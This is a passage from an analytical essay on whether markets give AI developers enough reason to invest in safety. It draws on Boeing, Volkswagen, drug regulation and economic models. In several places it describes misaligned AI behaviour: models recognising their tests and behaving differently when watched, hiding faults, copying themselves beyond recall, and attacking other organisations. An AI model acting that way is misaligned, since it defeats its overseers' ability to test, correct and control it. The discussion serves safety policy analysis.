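| 1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

If a model recognises most of its tests, a clean result is almost no evidence that it is aligned. One audit team in four failed to find the problem. If an audit missed a misaligned model at that rate, a clean result would still cut the risk by nearly three-quarters. So a developer with a lot to lose has good reason to pay for better audits, provided that it takes the original 10% risk seriously and is willing to delay a launch because of the results.

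Ordinary products have occasionally behaved differently in tests too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and AI developers could catch some hidden faults by monitoring models in real use. But people at Volkswagen knew about the deception because they had put it there, whereas the developer of a misaligned AI could be among those deceived.

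### Whether MCAS was misaligned

This difference supports an objection to using the 737 MAX as a precedent. MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as Boeing had designed it to. Researchers often call an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its designers want, even if it makes mistakes. By that definition MCAS was aligned, so the crashes are a precedent for accidents with aligned systems and are weak evidence about a system with aims of its own.

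The aircraft as a whole, including its sensors, did something Boeing had not intended, but that does not mean MCAS had an aim. Boeing's engineers could read the rules MCAS followed, and a false sensor reading would have produced the same dive in a simulator as it did over the Java Sea. They did not need to worry that the software would behave well in testing and then misbehave with passengers on board.

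The comparison between the companies still holds despite this objection, because Boeing's financial stake, its tight schedule and its engineers' scattered knowledge of the danger did not depend on whether the software had aims. If a company in that position missed a fault that realistic simulator tests could have revealed, we should not expect a similar company to do better with a fault that may never appear during testing.

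AI developers can correct a known fault much faster than Boeing could, as OpenAI did with its flattering model. But a developer can withdraw a model quickly only if it has noticed the problem and still controls every copy. It might not be able to recall an agent that had copied itself to other companies' servers.

### Harm to customers and to strangers

Trout finds that markets already encourage AI developers to prevent frequent accidents that harm customers. One example is "hallucination", where a model presents invented claims as fact. Unreliable answers discourage banks and other cautious businesses from using AI for important work, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. For faults like this, making a model safer is almost the same task as improving it.

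Reducing the chance of a rare catastrophe does not attract customers, because they cannot see the reduction and it does not improve their service. Trout finds that developers' incentives are most distorted for catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. OpenAI's safeguards were weaker in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in than in ChatGPT, which fits this pattern.

Economists usually worry that a company will be too poor to pay for a catastrophe, and Trout had treated this as the main problem in earlier work. In the later paper he asked whether AI companies could survive a $20bn bill, about the most that insurers might cover for a single company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300bn and $60bn. Their valuations in 2026 were several times higher, which strengthens his conclusion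 that inability to pay is not the main distortion of companies' incentives, at least for accidents of that size. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would act very differently if they had to keep $20bn or even $80bn in cash in case of a major accident.

Trout thinks the race for customers and investment matters more. Spending on computing power reliably produces better models, while research into rare catastrophes may produce nothing a company can sell. Competitors can also copy the results, so the company that funds the research gets only part of the benefit. A start-up that is losing money may reasonably think it is more likely to fail from falling behind than from causing a disaster.

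His evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is weaker than his explanation of why they might. He cites reports of rushed safety evaluations, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers thought safety research should have a higher priority. But the survey doesn't measure how much companies spend on safety or establish that it is too little. The pauses of 2026 also count somewhat against him, because OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays despite competition, though only after their models had attacked other organisations.

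### How a customer's losses reach the developer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models more exactly how the market rewards safety. It considers one AI developer that sells to competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty, and the developer pays nothing directly. The developer still has a reason to prevent the error, because it can negotiate a higher fee for a safer chatbot.

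In the model, the developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency next decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. An agency's cost for each sale, before the fee, is

*c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is what a sale would cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* reflects how expensive errors are. The developer has an amount *n* of safety data, and the agency has *k*. The exponent *ρ* is less than one because the developer's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. *β* determines how quickly more data reduces errors, with each extra piece helping less than the one before.

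Suppose that further training would cost the developer $10m and save each of ten agencies $3m. The developer will do the training if bargaining lets it collect half of the $30m saving, because its fees then rise by $15m, but not if it can collect only a quarter, or $7.5m. In the second case the agencies would be better off paying the full $10m between them, but each negotiates separately, so nobody arranges a joint payment. This is why Tsoy finds that the developer may spend too little on safety even when everyone in the market would profit if it spent more.

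Competition among the agencies has mixed effects on safety spending. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the agencies spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces their profits, which gives them less reason to spend. The developer has more reason to invest when there are more agencies, because it can charge all of them for the same improvement. The main model has only one developer, so it does not cover races between developers.

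This result supports the argument that a misaligned product is bad for business, since the developer invests in safety without being liable for accidents. However, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that follow scaling laws, declining in a regular way as training data increases. The model also assumes that accidents rise in proportion to the agencies' use of the chatbot. Both assumptions are reasonable for bad advice about cancellations, which happens often enough to measure, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes. If training taught a model to hide its faults, recorded errors could keep falling as predicted while the chance of a disaster stayed the same. Unless the law or the public held the agencies responsible, an accident that hurt only strangers would also cost them nothing, so they would not pay the developer to prevent it.

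### Why drug companies rarely race to cut safety

Drug companies also compete fiercely, and each month of delay loses them sales. Yet Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, observe that drug companies rarely compete by cutting corners on safety. Drawing on work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, they explain that a company that tried would face rejection by regulators, expensive lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Doctors and patients also prefer medicines with good evidence behind them. These pressures raise the minimum standard for every competitor, but Grey and Segerie think they are much weaker for AI companies.

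The history of drugs largely supports this explanation. Massengill skipped a simple animal test that the law did not require, and since 1938 no American company has been able to gain a lead over its rivals legally by doing the same. But "rarely" fits testing before a drug goes on sale better than it fits what happens afterwards. Merck completed the trials it needed to sell Vioxx, then responded slowly to signs of heart attacks. Grey and Segerie themselves write that the maker of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, kept marketing it aggressively after learning that it was addictive.

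A rule requiring proof of safety before release could stop AI developers from racing to shorten their tests, which one well-intentioned company cannot do alone. A drug affects patients in a trial much as it affects other patients, so the rule would work less well for AI than for drugs if AI systems behaved differently when tested, making the tests unreliable.

### Whether misalignment will give survivable warnings

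Aviation and medicine became safer partly because people survived disasters, studied them and changed the rules to prevent more. Grey and Segerie point out that this method fails for a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Developers would have to prevent such a catastrophe the first time, so success depends on whether smaller failures come first and whether anyone acts on them.

Developers' response to early failures gives some reason for optimism. AI systems have already misbehaved in many visible ways. Although the break-ins of 2026 did little damage, they led several companies to search their records and improve their controls. If systems become dangerous gradually, clumsy failures by weaker models could show developers what to fix before stronger models can do great harm.

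Two of the difficulties Karnofsky describes in Cold Takes, however, suggest that a developer's incentives may not catch misalignment. Present systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters most, just as experiments on mice cannot reveal everything about human disease. People also cannot safely test how a system would behave if it had the power to take control, because a realistic test would require giving it that power. Karnofsky imagines an executive who points to a falling number of incidents and predicts that a large enough model will have none. A colleague replies that the systems may be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

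The value of warnings depends on how many minor accidents happen for each catastrophe, and on how many a developer needs to see before it acts. If there are *r* minor accidents for each catastrophe, in random order, the chance that a catastrophe arrives before *w* warnings is

*1 − [r / (r + 1)]^w*

| Minor accidents for each catastrophe | Chance that a catastrophe comes first, if the developer acts after one warning | The same, if it acts after three |
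|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 9 | 10% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% |

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that acting on a warning removes the danger completely. It shows why Boeing's delay after the first crash and OpenAI's missed warnings matter so much. Stronger incentives could make a developer act on the first warning instead of the third, but they cannot produce warnings if a misaligned system gives none.

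### When the developer would share the loss

A global catastrophe would also harm the people who run AI companies, and their families. They would lose everything whatever the courts did, so the greatest dangers should give them the strongest reason to be careful. This seems to solve the problem of a company that cannot pay for all the harm it does.

Even then, they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss. Suppose the founder of an AI company would accept a 1% chance of dying in return for the wealth and fame from building a revolutionary system. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same decision exposes about eight billion other people to the same risk, which amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Most of them never agreed to the risk and would receive much less of the reward.

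Sharing the loss also does not correct a producer's mistaken estimate of the risk. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management kept $1.9bn of their own money in trades they wrongly thought were safe. A founder who is confident that he has solved alignment will likewise not be deterred by a catastrophe he does not expect.

A high estimate of the risk isn't always enough to make a developer stop, either. Trout notes that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Anthropic continued to build more powerful models. Continuing can be rational and sincere if a company expects its rivals to go ahead anyway. In Karnofsky's imagined debate, the executive says he is trying to prevent the disaster of a competitor getting to market first.

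Suppose a developer thinks its own system would have an 8% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a rival's a 12% chance, and that whoever builds first will decide the outcome. If it stops, it expects the rival to go ahead with 90% probability, which leaves a 10.8% chance of catastrophe, so it concludes that continuing would reduce the danger. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to continue. The rival may make the same calculation with the figures reversed. Everyone would be safer if both stopped, but each believes that stopping alone would make things worse.

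The American nuclear industry shows that competitors can sometimes get out of this position. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that an accident at any company could ruin all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and puts pressure on badly run ones. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, but it has worked alongside a federal regulator that can revoke licences. The owners already had a financial reason to watch each other, because a 1975 law required them to share the cost of any very large accident, yet they did not create an effective system of mutual inspection until Three Mile Island made the danger real to them.

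AI companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is very far from being able to play a similar role. Without some way to restrain each other, even companies that care only about humanity's welfare face what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release, there is a 40% chance that at least one will release it, and the others' caution will not protect them.
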